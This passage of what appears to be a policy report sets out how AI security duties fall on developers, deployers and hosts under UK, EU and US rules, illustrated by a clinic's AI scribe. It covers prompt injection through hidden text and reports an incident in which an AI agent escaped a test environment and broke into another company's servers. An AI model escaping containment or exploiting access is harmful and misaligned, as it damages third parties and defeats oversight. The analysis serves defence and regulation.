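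In this model, competition generally leads the customers to spend more on safety than would maximise the industry's profits. The provider may spend too little, because its fees do not capture all the benefit of its spending. Making the provider liable leads to a similar outcome, since the provider may pass the cost on in higher fees. A minimum safety requirement raises spending, but a strict one lowers profits and could drive the provider out of the market.

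Two assumptions limit how far this applies to security. Tsoy assumes that customers know before they negotiate how much the provider has spent, but a clinic usually doesn't. The model also covers errors such as bad advice, which more training data can reduce, but not attackers who adapt to a defence. Tsoy does note that the formula for accident costs has the same form as one that Gordon and Loeb used for security breaches in 2002.

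### What the UK code asks of each party

The UK government's voluntary code has 13 principles and lists the parties each one mainly addresses. Besides Developers and System Operators, these include Data Custodians, who control data permissions and look after the data's integrity. The clinic is the custodian of its patient records, and the model developer may be the custodian of its training data.

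| Principle | Mainly addresses | Example of what it requires |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Raise awareness of threats | Developers, System Operators, Data Custodians | Train staff in AI security according to their roles |
| 2. Design for security | Developers, System Operators | Give the AI system only the permissions it needs on other systems |
| 3. Evaluate threats and manage risks | Developers, System Operators | Analyse AI-specific attacks, and do so again when a setting changes |
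| 4. Enable human responsibility | Developers, System Operators | Support human oversight with technical measures where it serves to control a risk |
| 5. Identify, track and protect assets | Developers, System Operators, Data Custodians | Keep an inventory; Developers protect confidential weights |
| 6. Secure the infrastructure | Developers, System Operators | Publish a policy for reporting vulnerabilities, and test an incident plan |
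| 7. Secure the supply chain | Developers, System Operators, Data Custodians | System Operators justify in writing any poorly documented model they use |
| 8. Document data, models and prompts | Developers | Record where public training data came from |
| 9. Test and evaluate | Developers, System Operators | Developers test before release; System Operators test before deployment |
| 10. Communicate with users and people affected | Names no party, but mostly concerns System Operators | Tell users where and how the system stores and uses their data |
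| 11. Maintain updates | Developers, System Operators | Developers supply patches where possible; System Operators pass them on |
| 12. Monitor behaviour | Developers, System Operators | System Operators log system and user actions |
| 13. Dispose of data and models | Developers, System Operators | Delete data and configuration details securely |

Only Principle 8 addresses a single party, so the headings show very little about who does what, and anyone dividing up the work has to read the individual provisions. Some are clear, such as those on testing, but others give the same task to both parties. For example, both must ensure that the system can withstand attacks, so each may assume that the other has dealt with prompt injection.

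The code requires Developers to keep an audit trail of their system's design and to test the system, but it only recommends that they share the documentation and test findings with System Operators. It does require an outside Developer to give System Operators the information they need to guide their users. This may not include test findings, so a clinic that wants the injection test results for its scribe should ask for them in the contract.

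ETSI, a European standards body, has turned the code into a standard. In April 2025 it published a technical specification that, by ETSI's count, expands the 13 principles into 72 trackable items. ETSI's *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025) followed in December as a full European Standard, EN 304 223. National standards bodies had until 30 September 2026 to adopt it and withdraw any conflicting standards. The UK government had said it would update its code to mirror ETSI's standard. According to techUK's *ETSI sets out new European standard to strengthen AI cyber security*, the standard builds on the code and a set of international guidelines from 2023.

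The standard keeps the same principles and addresses them to the same parties, so it does not resolve the overlaps. It does make the roles a little clearer, as System Operators now include organisations responsible for a system's ongoing maintenance. ETSI also notes that a System Operator can be a deployer under the EU's AI Act, and can become a provider if it changes the system.

### The cloud industry's shared responsibility model

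Cloud companies faced a similar problem before AI, because they ran the computers while their customers chose the software and data. AWS's *Shared Responsibility Model* makes AWS responsible for security "of" the cloud, which includes the buildings and hardware, and leaves customers responsible for security "in" the cloud, which includes protecting their data and deciding who can access it.

How security duties are divided between AWS and its customers depends on the service. A customer who rents a virtual computer has to update its operating system and configure its firewall. A customer who rents only file storage leaves both to AWS, but still has to set permissions on the files. AWS's *Incident response in Amazon Bedrock* likewise makes AWS responsible for responding to incidents in the Bedrock service itself, and customers responsible for responding to those on their own side.

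Microsoft has adapted the shared responsibility model for AI by dividing a system into the platform that runs the AI model, the application built on it, and the way people use the application. Whoever performs a task is generally responsible for its security. Microsoft advises organisations to start with packaged products, which leave them the least to secure, and to build their own models only if they have deep expertise. Microsoft has a commercial interest in this advice because it sells such products, but the advice also suits a clinic with no security staff.

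This approach relies mainly on the control test. The test works well for passwords, servers and software updates, where each task has an obvious owner, but less well for prompt injection, which can involve things that both parties control. In EchoLeak, the malicious email was part of the customer's data, but the assistant that acted on it was Microsoft's product, and the data left through Microsoft's software. A rule making customers responsible for protecting their data would have given the customer a duty it could not carry out.

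Control over a setting can also be of little use to a party that doesn't know about the setting or understand its risks. In *AWS destroyed the value proposition for Bedrock*, Securosis accepts that customers are responsible for their own configuration, but objects that AWS introduced its data-sharing option of June 2026, since withdrawn, without warning. Anyone with a suitable access key could turn on sharing for the whole account with one command, before the security team had heard of the option. *Lessons from Penetration Tests on Large-Scale Agent Systems* (2026) criticizes AI developers more broadly for often leaving security to end users who cannot fully assess the risks.

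### The 2023 guidelines: more responsibility upstream

In November 2023 the NCSC and the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) published *Guidelines for secure AI system development* with agencies from 16 other countries. The guidelines say that providers of AI components should take responsibility for the security of users further down the chain, because those users usually lack the visibility or expertise to understand and address the risks of the systems they use.

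A provider should build in protections where it can and make the most secure settings the default. If it offers a riskier capability, it should explain the danger and have customers opt in. It should also tell users which risks it cannot remove and advise them on safe use. AWS had customers opt in to its data-sharing option but, by Securosis' account, did not explain the danger adequately.

These guidelines divide security duties between the company that trained the model and companies that build on it. A company that builds on someone else's model counts as a "provider" and also as a "user" of that model. In the clinic example, the model developer owes protection to the scribe company, which owes it to the clinic. The scribe company also has to check its supplier's security and restrict what its own product can do. The guidelines are advice, however, and do not decide who compensates the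 clinic after a breach.

### The case for each allocation

The argument for putting the main burden on developers is that they know how their models fail and can lower costs by protecting every customer with one improvement. The main objection, as the invented example shows, is that a fully compensated deployer has no financial reason to take care. A real deployer always has something to lose, because compensation does not restore its patients' trust, but the less it stands to lose, the weaker its reason to restrict what an agent can reach. Developers can also object that they do not know which data or tools a deployer will connect.

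Regulators have good reason to start with the deployer, because it is the party they can find. Reed and colleagues accept that the organisation using the AI should remain primarily responsible, since it governs the service in which the AI acts. This also helps the person harmed, who may not know that other companies are involved. CoSAI's *AI Shared Responsibility Framework* (2026), from an industry coalition on AI security, describes how a Canadian court made an airline pay a customer $812.02 after its chatbot contradicted its bereavement policy. The chatbot's error was not the result of an attack, but a customer harmed by an attack would also need one company to hold responsible.

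Reed and colleagues object to stopping there, because the deployer would be liable for risks it can't understand or control. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* notes that the person who approves the last step is exposed to liability, while the designer of the component that caused the error may not be. In the clinic, that person is the clinician who signs the letter.

One answer is to let the deployer pass the demand on to the developer. The UK's financial regulator requires firms that outsource work to make their suppliers disclose problems and open their premises and data to inspection. Reed and colleagues say this led suppliers to offer special terms for financial customers, but they expect AI companies to resist similar terms for agents, whose actions are hard to predict. A single clinic has much less bargaining power than a bank, so this approach works least well for the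 small deployers that most need it.

Sharing the burden fits the facts best, since developers and deployers can usually each provide part of the defence. In CyberScoop's *Putting an end to the AI cyber responsibility turf wars*, the security executives Matt Keating and Malcolm Harkins, who both work for companies that sell security services, compare the arrangement to a building. The developer builds to code, and the organisation that moves in adds smoke detectors and escape routes. The comparison is reasonable, but it leaves out the hard cases, in which each party says the other's part failed.

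CoSAI tries to prevent such disputes by requiring exactly one accountable party for each component. In its main example, an attacker uses prompt injection to get personal data out of a customer service chatbot. The model's developer is accountable for the model's susceptibility and for documenting known weaknesses. The platform is accountable for keeping customers' systems separate. The application developer is accountable for checking inputs and restricting the chatbot's access to data. The deployer is accountable for deciding which data the chatbot may access and for having an incident plan.

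This is more useful than giving all four companies a duty to "ensure security", because each company can check its own part. It shows who has to repair what, but not how to divide the loss when two parts fail together. A conduct rule like the one in the invented example could divide it by making each company pay for breaches that its own missing precaution made possible.

The EU's Cyber Resilience Act mainly addresses manufacturers, while California's SB 468 addresses deployers. The evidence supports making each precaution the duty of the company that controls the weak point, and requiring any company that knows of the weakness to tell that company. Where several companies could take the same precaution, the duty should fall first on the one that can do so at the lowest cost.

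### Dividing the work in three kinds of arrangement

The table applies these tests to the attacks in the previous section. The clinic's scribe company is the customer in the first column and the product maker in the second.

| Attack | Hosted model | Packaged product | Open-weight model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt injection | Developer trains and tests the model; customer restricts tools and outgoing data | Product maker restricts tools and outgoing data; deployer chooses which records the product can reach | Developer tests before release; whoever runs the copy does the rest |
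| Data poisoning | Developer checks its training data; customer checks its fine-tuning examples | Product maker checks its examples and its choice of model | Developer checks and documents the data before release; anyone who fine-tunes checks their own examples |
| Extraction of training data | Each company keeps sensitive data out of any training it does | Product maker keeps one client's data away from the others | Anyone who fine-tunes keeps sensitive data out |
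| Theft of weights | Developer and host each guard their own copies | Product maker passes this duty to its suppliers | Nobody needs to guard public weights; the owner guards a private fine-tuned version |
| Stolen keys and passwords | Customer guards its keys; host spots unusual use and cancels keys | Product maker guards its keys; deployer guards staff logins | Whoever runs the server guards access to it |

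With a hosted model, the scribe company sends requests to someone else's computers. It cannot retrain the model, so the model developer has to work on making it resist injection and report the results. The scribe company knows what its product is for, so it can easily block web addresses and tools that a letter-writing assistant never needs. The host has to keep customers' data separate and watch for misuse. It should also tell the developer about attacks on the model.

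The UK government's code recommends that Developers retest after a major update and help System Operators prepare for it, for instance by offering early access. The scribe company should then repeat its own tests, since only it can check the model together with its templates and tools.

If the clinic buys the scribe as a packaged product, it sees only the settings. The scribe company has nearly all the technical duties, including those it must get its own suppliers to carry out. The clinic should protect its staff logins, give the scribe access only to the records it needs, and report odd drafts.

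The clinician's sign-off is a weak defence against attack. A busy clinician can correct a wrong word but may not notice a missing allergy. If the scribe company relies on this check, Principle 4 of the code requires technical measures to support it. The scribe could, for example, show the allergies from the patient's record beside every draft, using ordinary software that a hidden instruction cannot influence.

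Suppose the scribe company instead downloads an open-weight model and runs it on its own servers. The developer cannot patch this copy and may not know it exists. The scribe company controls the running model and must do the work of both customer and host, but it often lacks the developer's knowledge of how the model fails.

The UK code accepts that some of its provisions apply less to open-source models. Developers must supply patches only "where possible", and must have plans for reducing risk where they cannot. ETSI's *Guide to Cyber Security for AI Models and Systems* (2025) describes how a small organisation that releases a language model for legal work could do this. The organisation would issue updates roughly every month, announce them on community forums and a mailing list, and ask users to email it about strange behaviour. It would advise customers who cannot upgrade from an old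 version to run it in a sandbox, a closed environment that limits the damage a program can do.

These measures are sensible, but they reach only people who are watching for them. A law firm that pays the developer for support will probably hear about a flaw, but a company that copied the model from another website two years ago probably won't. If a company that hears about the flaw has fine-tuned its copy, it has to repeat the fine-tuning on the new version and test the result.

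In the invented example, suppose that the developer's precaution is a patch and that only half of deployers install it. If deployers do nothing else, the average chance of a breach is 7%, and the total cost is $150,000 per deployer. With the deployer's precaution alone, the total cost is still $140,000, so it is now cheaper to hold the deployer liable than the developer. This is true whenever fewer than about 58% of deployers install the patch. The total cost is still lowest, at $110,000, when both take precautions, so the developer should keep issuing patches.

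The developer's most valuable work therefore comes before release, while it still holds the only copy. It should test the model against adaptive attacks, record where the training data came from and describe the weaknesses that remain. The code also requires it to publish cryptographic hashes, short strings calculated from the files, so that users can confirm nobody has altered their download. After release, the developer should keep one permanent public page for security notices, because it has no other way to reach people it cannot identify.

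The company running the model has to do its part by recording which version it uses, following the developer's notices and replacing its copy when necessary. NCSC and CISA also advise treating downloaded weights as untrusted code, because a malicious file could run commands on the computer that loads it. The company should scan the files and open them in isolation first.

A small company that cannot manage all this could use an inference host that offers the same open-weight model. The host controls the running copy and knows who its customers are, so it can replace a flawed version for all of them and notify them. This restores much of the ability to fix the model centrally, which the developer gave up by releasing the weights. But it also gives the host access to the company's prompts, which would have stayed private on the company's own servers.

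## What the law requires of developers

Developers that sell in the EU have security duties under two main laws, the AI Act and the Cyber Resilience Act. A new Product Liability Directive also makes them compensate people harmed by their defective software. In the United States, California, New York and Illinois have passed laws for the largest developers of frontier models, the most capable models at any given time.

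Many of these duties do not apply yet. The AI Act's detailed cybersecurity requirements cover only high-risk systems, those that could seriously affect people's health, safety or rights. In July 2026 the EU postponed these requirements in an amendment called the Digital Omnibus on AI. *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, from the law firm Cuatrecasas, lists the new dates, and *Overview of the Code of Practice* (artificialintelligenceact.eu, 2025) lists the dates for general-purpose models.

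| Rules | Start date |
|---|---|
| AI Act: general-purpose models | 2 August 2025 for new models; 2 August 2027 for models released before then |
| AI Act: stand-alone high-risk systems, for example in employment or education | 2 December 2027 |
| AI Act: high-risk systems in products with their own EU safety rules, such as medical devices | 2 August 2028 |
| Cyber Resilience Act | 11 September 2026 for reporting; 11 December 2027 for most other duties |
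| Product Liability Directive | Products marketed after 9 December 2026 |
| California's SB 53 | 1 January 2026 |
| New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 | 1 January 2027 |

The clinic's scribe would be high-risk under the AI Act if it counted as a medical device that an independent body has to certify. A scribe that only drafts letters may not be high-risk, in which case the Act's cybersecurity requirements would not apply to it.

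The AI Act exempts high-risk systems that were on the market before these dates unless their design changes significantly. The Cyber Resilience Act imposes only its reporting duties on products put on the market before 11 December 2027, unless a product is substantially modified later.

### When a hosted model falls under the Cyber Resilience Act

The Cyber Resilience Act covers "products with digital elements", which are software or hardware that can connect to a device or network. On 27 July 2026 the European Commission approved guidance on what this includes. The guidance is not binding, because only the Court of Justice of the EU can interpret the Act authoritatively, but national authorities will probably follow it.

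The law firm Orrick's *EU Cyber Resilience Act* (2026) explains that, under the guidance, software is a product if users receive it and run it on their own systems. A phone app is a product, but a web application that people use only through a browser usually is not. A model that customers use through an interface also runs remotely, so it is normally a service outside the Act.

The European Commission seems to have changed its mind about remote access to software. Its March 2026 draft, *Commission guidance on the application of Regulation (EU) 2024/2847 (Cyber Resilience Act)* (2026), treated remote access like a download, as creating a new copy for the user. The final version, as quoted by the law firm Lewis Silkin, excludes software "merely accessed by the user", but only "on that basis alone".

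The qualification matters because remote software can still be part of a product that the user has installed. SCHUTZWERK's *The new CRA guidance in practice* (2026), by a security consultancy, lists three conditions, all of which must hold:

- The software processes data at a distance from the product.
- Without it, the product could not perform one of its functions.
- The product's manufacturer designed and developed the software, or took responsibility for its design and development.

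Suppose clinicians install the scribe company's app. The company's own cloud software, which sends the transcript to the model and returns the draft, meets all three conditions, so it is part of the product even if it runs on AWS's computers. The language model meets the first two, since the app can't draft letters without it, but it does not meet the third if it is another company's standard service. SCHUTZWERK reaches the same conclusion about generic cloud storage from an outside supplier.

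| Arrangement | Is the model under the Act? |
|---|---|
| Clinicians use the scribe only in a browser | Normally no, and neither is the scribe |
| Installed app that calls another company's standard model | Probably not, but the scribe company must assess the model as a dependency |
| Installed app that calls a model the scribe company developed or commissioned | Yes, as part of the app |
| The model developer's own installed app | Yes, as part of the app |
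| Installed app with a model inside it that runs on the clinic's computer | Yes, as a component of the app |

The Act can therefore cover a model when people use it through its developer's phone app, but not when the scribe company calls the same model through an interface. A version that the scribe company has fine-tuned is harder to classify because both companies have shaped it, so the scribe company would be wise to treat that version as its own.

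The boundary can also be hard to draw inside one company. DIGITALEUROPE, a technology industry association, observed in *Towards clear guidance for remote data processing under the CRA* (2025) that a bank may have designed most of its systems to support its mobile app, directly or indirectly. SCHUTZWERK recommends listing each remote function and recording what the product would do without it.

An open-weight model runs on the systems of whoever downloads it, so it can be a product. The Act defines software as computer code, which leaves some doubt about weights alone, but developers usually supply them with code to run them. A free release of open-source software is not normally "placed on the market" unless the developer makes money from it in other ways. Orrick explains that this exemption requires openly shared source code and a licence that lets anyone use, modify and redistribute it.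 Some open-weight models have licences that restrict their use, so their developers should not rely on the exemption. The Act also covers products that a business supplies free of charge.

If the clinic chooses a browser-based scribe that is not high-risk, neither the Cyber Resilience Act nor the AI Act's cybersecurity requirements will protect the clinic. It has to rely on data protection law and its contract.

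### Design

Under the Cyber Resilience Act, a manufacturer starts with a cybersecurity risk assessment. The Act's essential requirements, reproduced on cyberresilienceact.eu, begin with a general duty to ensure "an appropriate level of cybersecurity based on the risks". They also require the product to reach the market without known exploitable vulnerabilities and with secure default settings. The manufacturer must protect data from unauthorised access, limit the routes an attacker could use, reduce the impact of incidents and provide logs of security-related activity.

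For the scribe, a secure default could mean that the agent cannot open web pages or send email until a clinic turns on those functions. Limiting the impact of an incident could mean giving the agent access to only one patient's record at a time. Neither measure depends on the model recognising an attack.

The manufacturer must check the components it buys or downloads, in proportion to their risk. Its finished product as a whole must comply with the Act, though the manufacturer isn't responsible for making each open-source component comply separately. It must also keep a software bill of materials, a list of the product's components. For a language model, this list can show which version the product contains, so the manufacturer knows whether a security notice affects it, but it can't show whether someone poisoned the training data. The scribe company needs the model developer's records for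 that.

For high-risk systems, the AI Act deals with attacks on AI more directly. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) sets out the amended text. Article 15(5) requires systems to be resilient against outsiders who exploit vulnerabilities to alter their use, outputs or performance. Where appropriate, providers must have measures against:

- data poisoning;
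- model poisoning, which means tampering with pre-trained components;
- inputs designed to make the model err, also known as adversarial examples or model evasion;
- confidentiality attacks;
- flaws in the model.

Article 15(5) should cover prompt injection, although it does not name it. Hidden text in a referral letter is an input designed to make the model err, and it alters the scribe's output. Extraction of training data is also covered, as a confidentiality attack. The measures must "prevent, detect, respond to, resolve and control for" attacks, so a provider can meet part of this duty by containing attacks it cannot prevent, for example by blocking the route through which data would leave.

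High-risk systems must also record events automatically throughout their lifetime. Providers must keep any logs they control for at least six months, unless other laws, such as data protection law, provide otherwise. Six months is longer than many of the retention periods in the first section, but an event log need not contain every prompt. It could record which documents the scribe opened and which tools it used, and this would help to reconstruct an attack.

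### Testing

The Cyber Resilience Act requires manufacturers to run effective and regular tests throughout the support period. According to Orrick, the Commission's guidance requires them to review whether new threats call for new tests, rather than repeat the same ones mechanically. That requirement suits prompt injection, because attackers adapt to defences. If the scribe company reran the same list of injection attempts every quarter, it would probably not comply.

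Testing can itself be a security risk. In July 2026, an OpenAI agent escaped a supposedly isolated test environment and broke into servers at Hugging Face, another AI company. *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) reports that the agent used stolen credentials and a previously unknown vulnerability.

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on 16 November. In *People of the State of California v OpenAI Foundation*, the state alleges that OpenAI used a flawed environment to test models it knew were dangerous, without proper oversight and with safeguards removed, while misleading the public about its precautions. *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents* (Smalley, 2026) reports further allegations that OpenAI admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, and that it ignored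 signs of the escape in the weeks before the attack. The state relies on its laws against unfair competition and public nuisance. It wants a court order to change OpenAI's practices, repayment of money that people and organisations lost, and penalties of $2,500 per violation.

OpenAI replies that every major AI lab has identified the same challenge. It says it has published technical and independent reports, notified affected organisations and strengthened its safeguards. The court has not ruled on the allegations or OpenAI's defence.

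Product security law mainly protects people who use what a company puts on the market, but Hugging Face was not using an OpenAI product in this incident, and the danger came from a test. The case may show whether general law can fill that gap. The Iowa Attorney General's *MultiState Letter to OpenAI re Hugging Face* (2026) focuses more narrowly on OpenAI's failure to confirm that its test environment was isolated. A court can assess that precaution without deciding how well a model should follow instructions.

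### Release

The provider of a high-risk system must give deployers instructions that include the tested level of cybersecurity they can expect and the known and foreseeable circumstances that could change it. The scribe company should explain which tools the scribe could use during the test and how many attempts the attackers had, because a single success rate for attacks would not be enough. The company must also describe necessary maintenance, including software updates, and how to collect and read the logs.

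The scribe company may struggle to get this information from the company that trained the model. Under the EU's voluntary Code of Practice for general-purpose models, signatories provide documentation within 14 days when a company building on their models requests it. The Code's standard form includes training data, intended uses and energy consumption, but the overview of the Code lists no heading for security test results, so the scribe company may have to ask for those separately.

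A product can fall under both the AI Act and the Cyber Resilience Act. To avoid duplicate work, Article 12 of the latter, which Springlex's *Article 12 High-risk AI systems* (2024) reproduces, treats a high-risk system as meeting the AI Act's cybersecurity requirements if three conditions hold:

1. The product meets the Cyber Resilience Act's essential requirements.
2. The manufacturer's processes for handling vulnerabilities meet them too.
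3. The manufacturer's EU declaration of conformity, its formal statement that the product complies, demonstrates the protection that Article 15 of the AI Act requires.

The third condition means that a manufacturer must secure the model as well as other parts of the product, such as the login page. According to a recital (an explanatory passage in the law), the risk assessment should also consider data poisoning, adversarial attacks and, where relevant, risks to fundamental rights. Article 12 leaves the AI Act's requirements on accuracy and robustness in place. A high-risk scribe that works only in a browser normally falls outside the Cyber Resilience Act, so its provider cannot use Article 12 and must show compliance with Article 15 of the AI Act directly.

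### Support

A manufacturer must handle a product's vulnerabilities for at least five years, unless people will use the product for less time. If they will probably use it for longer, the support period must be longer too. The manufacturer must tell buyers at least the month and year in which support ends. Some of its reporting duties continue after that date.

Five years is a long time to support a product that contains a language model, since developers release new models every few months. A manufacturer may stop fixing an old version if users can move to the latest one without extra cost. SCHUTZWERK explains that ordinary testing and configuration do not count as extra cost, but new hardware does. If the scribe app runs its model on the clinic's own computers and the new model needs better hardware, the scribe company may have to keep supporting the old version.

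If the scribe company uses a hosted model, it may not control when that model is retired. If the developer withdraws a version after a year, the company needs a replacement that keeps its own product secure. The company should check the developer's retirement policy before promising five years of support.

An update requires a new conformity assessment if it is a "substantial modification", meaning that it changes the product's intended purpose or affects its compliance with the essential requirements, for example by creating risks that the manufacturer had not assessed. Security fixes normally don't qualify. An update's size and version number don't determine whether it qualifies. The law firm Addleshaw Goddard mentions, as possible examples, updates that materially alter data flows or add interfaces that outsiders can reach. Letting the scribe send email could be a substantial modification,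 even if it took only a few lines of code. Replacing its model might also be one, depending on what testing shows about the new model.

### When a deployer becomes the provider

Under Article 25 of the AI Act, a deployer takes on a provider's duties for a high-risk system in three situations:

- **It rebrands the system.** A hospital group puts its own name on a high-risk product that is already on the market. A contract can allocate the resulting obligations differently.
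- **It substantially modifies the system.** A hospital changes how a diagnostic product works, and the product remains high-risk.
- **It changes the purpose.** A clinic uses a general-purpose chatbot to decide which emergency patients to treat first, a use that the Act classes as high-risk.

In the last case, the clinic would have to meet Article 15(5) for a model it did not build. It would also need technical documentation, a quality management system and a conformity assessment. Few clinics could do this, so staff should know that using an existing tool in a new way can bring these duties.

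The original provider stops being the provider of that system, but it must cooperate with the new provider. Under the amended Act, this cooperation includes supplying documentation, disclosing known limitations and failure modes, and giving targeted technical access for testing. The disclosed failure modes should include any vulnerability to prompt injection.

However, the original provider does not have to help if it has clearly specified that nobody should turn its system into a high-risk one. This large exception is reasonable, because a developer should not have to support uses it has ruled out. But most developers have an incentive to make such a statement, and a clinic that overlooks it would take on all the duties of a provider without a right to the information it needs to fulfil them.

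Similarly, under the Cyber Resilience Act, anyone who substantially modifies a product and supplies it to others can become its manufacturer. If the change does not affect the security of the product as a whole, the new manufacturer is responsible only for the part it modified. A company that assembles components into a new product under its own name, as the scribe company does, is responsible for the whole product.

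### Extra duties for the most capable models

The AI Act has a separate category for general-purpose models with systemic risk. It presumes that a model belongs in this category if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations. Under Article 55, the provider of such a model must ensure adequate cybersecurity for the model and its physical infrastructure. This duty applies whether or not anyone uses the model in a high-risk system.

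The Code of Practice gives providers one way to comply. Signatories set a security goal that identifies the attackers they intend to withstand, including outsiders and their own staff. They then choose measures to meet it, including keeping a register of where the weights are stored, encrypting the weights, restricting access to them, screening staff and bringing in independent security testers. Signatories must protect the weights until they publish them or retire the model. A useful register would also list inference hosts, since they hold working copies.

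The Commission has been able to enforce the rules on general-purpose models since 2 August 2026. Providers may comply without following the Code, but they must then show that their own approach is adequate.

California's SB 53 relies more on disclosure. A large frontier developer must publish a safety framework and follow it. The framework must describe, among other things, how the developer protects unreleased weights from unauthorised modification or transfer by insiders and outsiders. The law does not prescribe specific measures, so a developer could publish a modest plan and follow it. The law also prohibits materially false statements about compliance, which lets the state act against a developer that promises more than it does.

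New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 take an approach similar to California's (The Paypers, *New York RAISE Act*, 2026). Illinois adds annual independent audits from 2028, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). Audits could address the main weakness of that approach, which is that outsiders can read a company's framework but can't easily see whether the company follows it.

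The security provisions in SB 53 focus on the theft of model weights and tampering with them. They do little to protect a clinic whose patient data leak through a prompt injection, and they don't cover smaller companies such as the scribe maker.

### Liability for insecure software

The EU's new Product Liability Directive (2024/2853) lets people claim compensation from the manufacturer of a defective product without proving negligence. They still have to prove the defect, the damage and the link between them. The Directive treats software, including AI systems, as a product however the manufacturer supplies it. The manufacturer of a browser-based scribe can therefore be liable even if the scribe falls outside the Cyber Resilience Act.

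Suppose hidden text in a referral letter causes the scribe to omit an allergy, and the patient has a serious reaction. The patient could claim against the scribe company, and perhaps against the model developer as the manufacturer of a defective component. Neither could reduce what it owes the patient by pointing out that an attacker wrote the text.

A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. Courts must consider, among other things, reasonably foreseeable use, safety-related cybersecurity requirements and the product's ability to keep learning after its release. If the product did not comply with a mandatory safety requirement, including one on cybersecurity, that was designed to prevent the kind of harm the patient suffered, the court presumes that the product was defective.

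Manufacturers have a defence if no one could have discovered the defect with the scientific and technical knowledge available. This defence probably doesn't cover prompt injection, because developers know about it even though they cannot fully prevent it. A manufacturer can also be liable if a product becomes defective after release because the manufacturer did not supply a necessary security update.

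The Directive has important limits:

- Only people can claim, so a clinic cannot use it to recover its own losses.
- It covers death, injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to private property, and the destruction or corruption of personal-use data. It does not cover a leak as such, for which a patient would normally rely on data protection law.
- It excludes free and open-source software that someone supplies outside a commercial activity, although a company that builds such software into its own product remains liable for that product.

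Compensation under the Directive goes to the patient, so the clinic still has its own reasons to take precautions. This avoids part of the problem in the previous section's invented example, where full compensation removed the deployer's financial reason to act.

### Enforcing "appropriate" security when no defence is complete

Both EU Acts require appropriate security, but no developer can stop every prompt injection. It is therefore unclear whether an authority could ever prove that a developer had broken the rule.

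Courts have faced the same difficulty with ordinary cybersecurity. *Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026) cites *ASIC v RI Advice Group*, a 2022 Australian case in which the court held that a financial services company had broken the law by managing a known cyber risk inadequately. The judge found that adequate controls can reduce such risk to an acceptable level, though not to zero. In a 2023 case about a hacked Bulgarian tax agency, the EU's Court of Justice ruled that a breach does not in itself prove that security was inappropriate, but that the organisation must prove its measures were appropriate. The AI Act similarly requires a provider to demonstrate compliance when an authority makes a reasoned request.

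The Commission's guidance on the Cyber Resilience Act clarifies what "appropriate" means. A manufacturer must judge the remaining risk against the product's purpose, users and foreseeable use. It cannot justify leaving a risk in place by its own budget, commercial strategy or risk tolerance alone. If the available measures do not adequately address the risk, the manufacturer may have to change the product's design, functions or intended purpose.

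Warning customers about a security flaw is not a substitute for fixing it. SCHUTZWERK gives the example of a control interface with no authentication. A note telling customers to use it only on trusted networks does not solve the problem. Similarly, an AI scribe company could not deal with prompt injection by telling clinics to avoid suspicious letters, since clinicians cannot see instructions hidden in white text on a white page.

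An authority can therefore ask whether the scribe needs to open web addresses, whether it can read more records than it needs for the letter, and whether the testers adapted their attacks to its defences. The authority can answer these practical questions without deciding what rate of successful attacks is acceptable.

The requirement that products have no known exploitable vulnerabilities is harder to apply to prompt injection, which is known and which attackers can exploit. If authorities applied the requirement to the basic weakness in language models, no company could sell a product that contained a language model. If they exempted prompt injection altogether, a company could knowingly sell a product with a flaw like EchoLeak. The requirement applies on the basis of the risk assessment and "where applicable", which allows a more sensible reading, in which the vulnerability is the complete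 route from a stranger's email to stolen data. A developer can block that route with ordinary software. The Commission has not confirmed this reading, and it has left the relationship between the two Acts to possible future guidance.

Technical standards would make enforcement easier. When a manufacturer follows a harmonised standard that the EU has listed in its Official Journal, authorities presume that the manufacturer meets the requirements the standard covers. In July 2026, the EU had not listed any for the Cyber Resilience Act (cyberresilienceact.eu, *On 27 July 2026, the Commission Published Its First Official Guidance*, 2026). ETSI's standard for AI security lacks that legal effect, but it can still help to show what competent developers do.

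What counts as appropriate will also change as newer models resist more attacks. A company that keeps using a much weaker model may find that choice increasingly hard to justify, especially if its product handles patient records. But an authority should compare whole products, because a weaker model with no web access can be safer than a stronger one that can send data anywhere.

Unpredictable behaviour is also a weak excuse. Blycha and colleagues argue that the legal test is whether a company could foresee the kind of harm, not exactly how it would happen. A scribe company may not be able to predict which hidden sentence will work against its model, but it knows that some will. If it has restricted what the scribe can do, tested it against adaptive attackers and kept it up to date, it may well have met its duties under both Acts even when an attack succeeds. It could still have to compensate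 an injured patient under the Directive.

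## What the law requires of deployers

Deployers' security duties come from general data protection law, rules for particular sectors and the EU's AI Act, whose duties for deployers of high-risk systems start in December 2027 at the earliest. A 2025 California bill, SB 468, would have given deployers of AI a detailed security duty of their own, but it failed.

### California's SB 468

SB 468, which Senator Becker introduced in February 2025, addressed businesses that deploy high-risk AI systems processing personal information. A system was high-risk if it assisted or replaced human decisions with legal or similarly significant effects, such as those on housing, employment, credit or health care. A tool that ranks patients for treatment would probably have qualified, but the clinic's scribe probably would not have, because California's definition covers systems that issue a simplified output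 such as a score, classification or recommendation.

The bill used the definition of "business" in the California Consumer Privacy Act, the state's main privacy law. That definition generally excludes non-profit organisations and companies below certain thresholds for revenue or data, so most small clinics would have been exempt.

A business covered by the bill would have had to maintain a written information security programme suited to its size, its resources, the amount of data it stores and the need for confidentiality. The bill lists twelve elements (text reproduced in CalMatters' *SB 468*, 2025).

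| Element | What the deployer would have had to do | Relevance to an AI system |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Other laws | Match the safeguards that other laws require for similar information | Nothing specific to AI |
| 2. Responsible staff | Name at least one employee to maintain the programme | The same person could manage the AI system's settings |
| 3. Risk assessment | Assess foreseeable risks, train staff, enforce policies and detect failures | Should include prompt injection, which is well known |
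| 4. Records off the premises | Set rules for how staff store, open and transport them | Could cover staff who use the AI system at home |
| 5. Discipline | Provide penalties for staff who break the rules | Could apply to pasting records into an unapproved chatbot |
| 6. Former employees | Stop them from opening records | Should include any AI accounts and access keys they still have |
| 7. Service providers | Choose capable ones and bind them by contract to protect the data | Covers the company that supplies the AI system |
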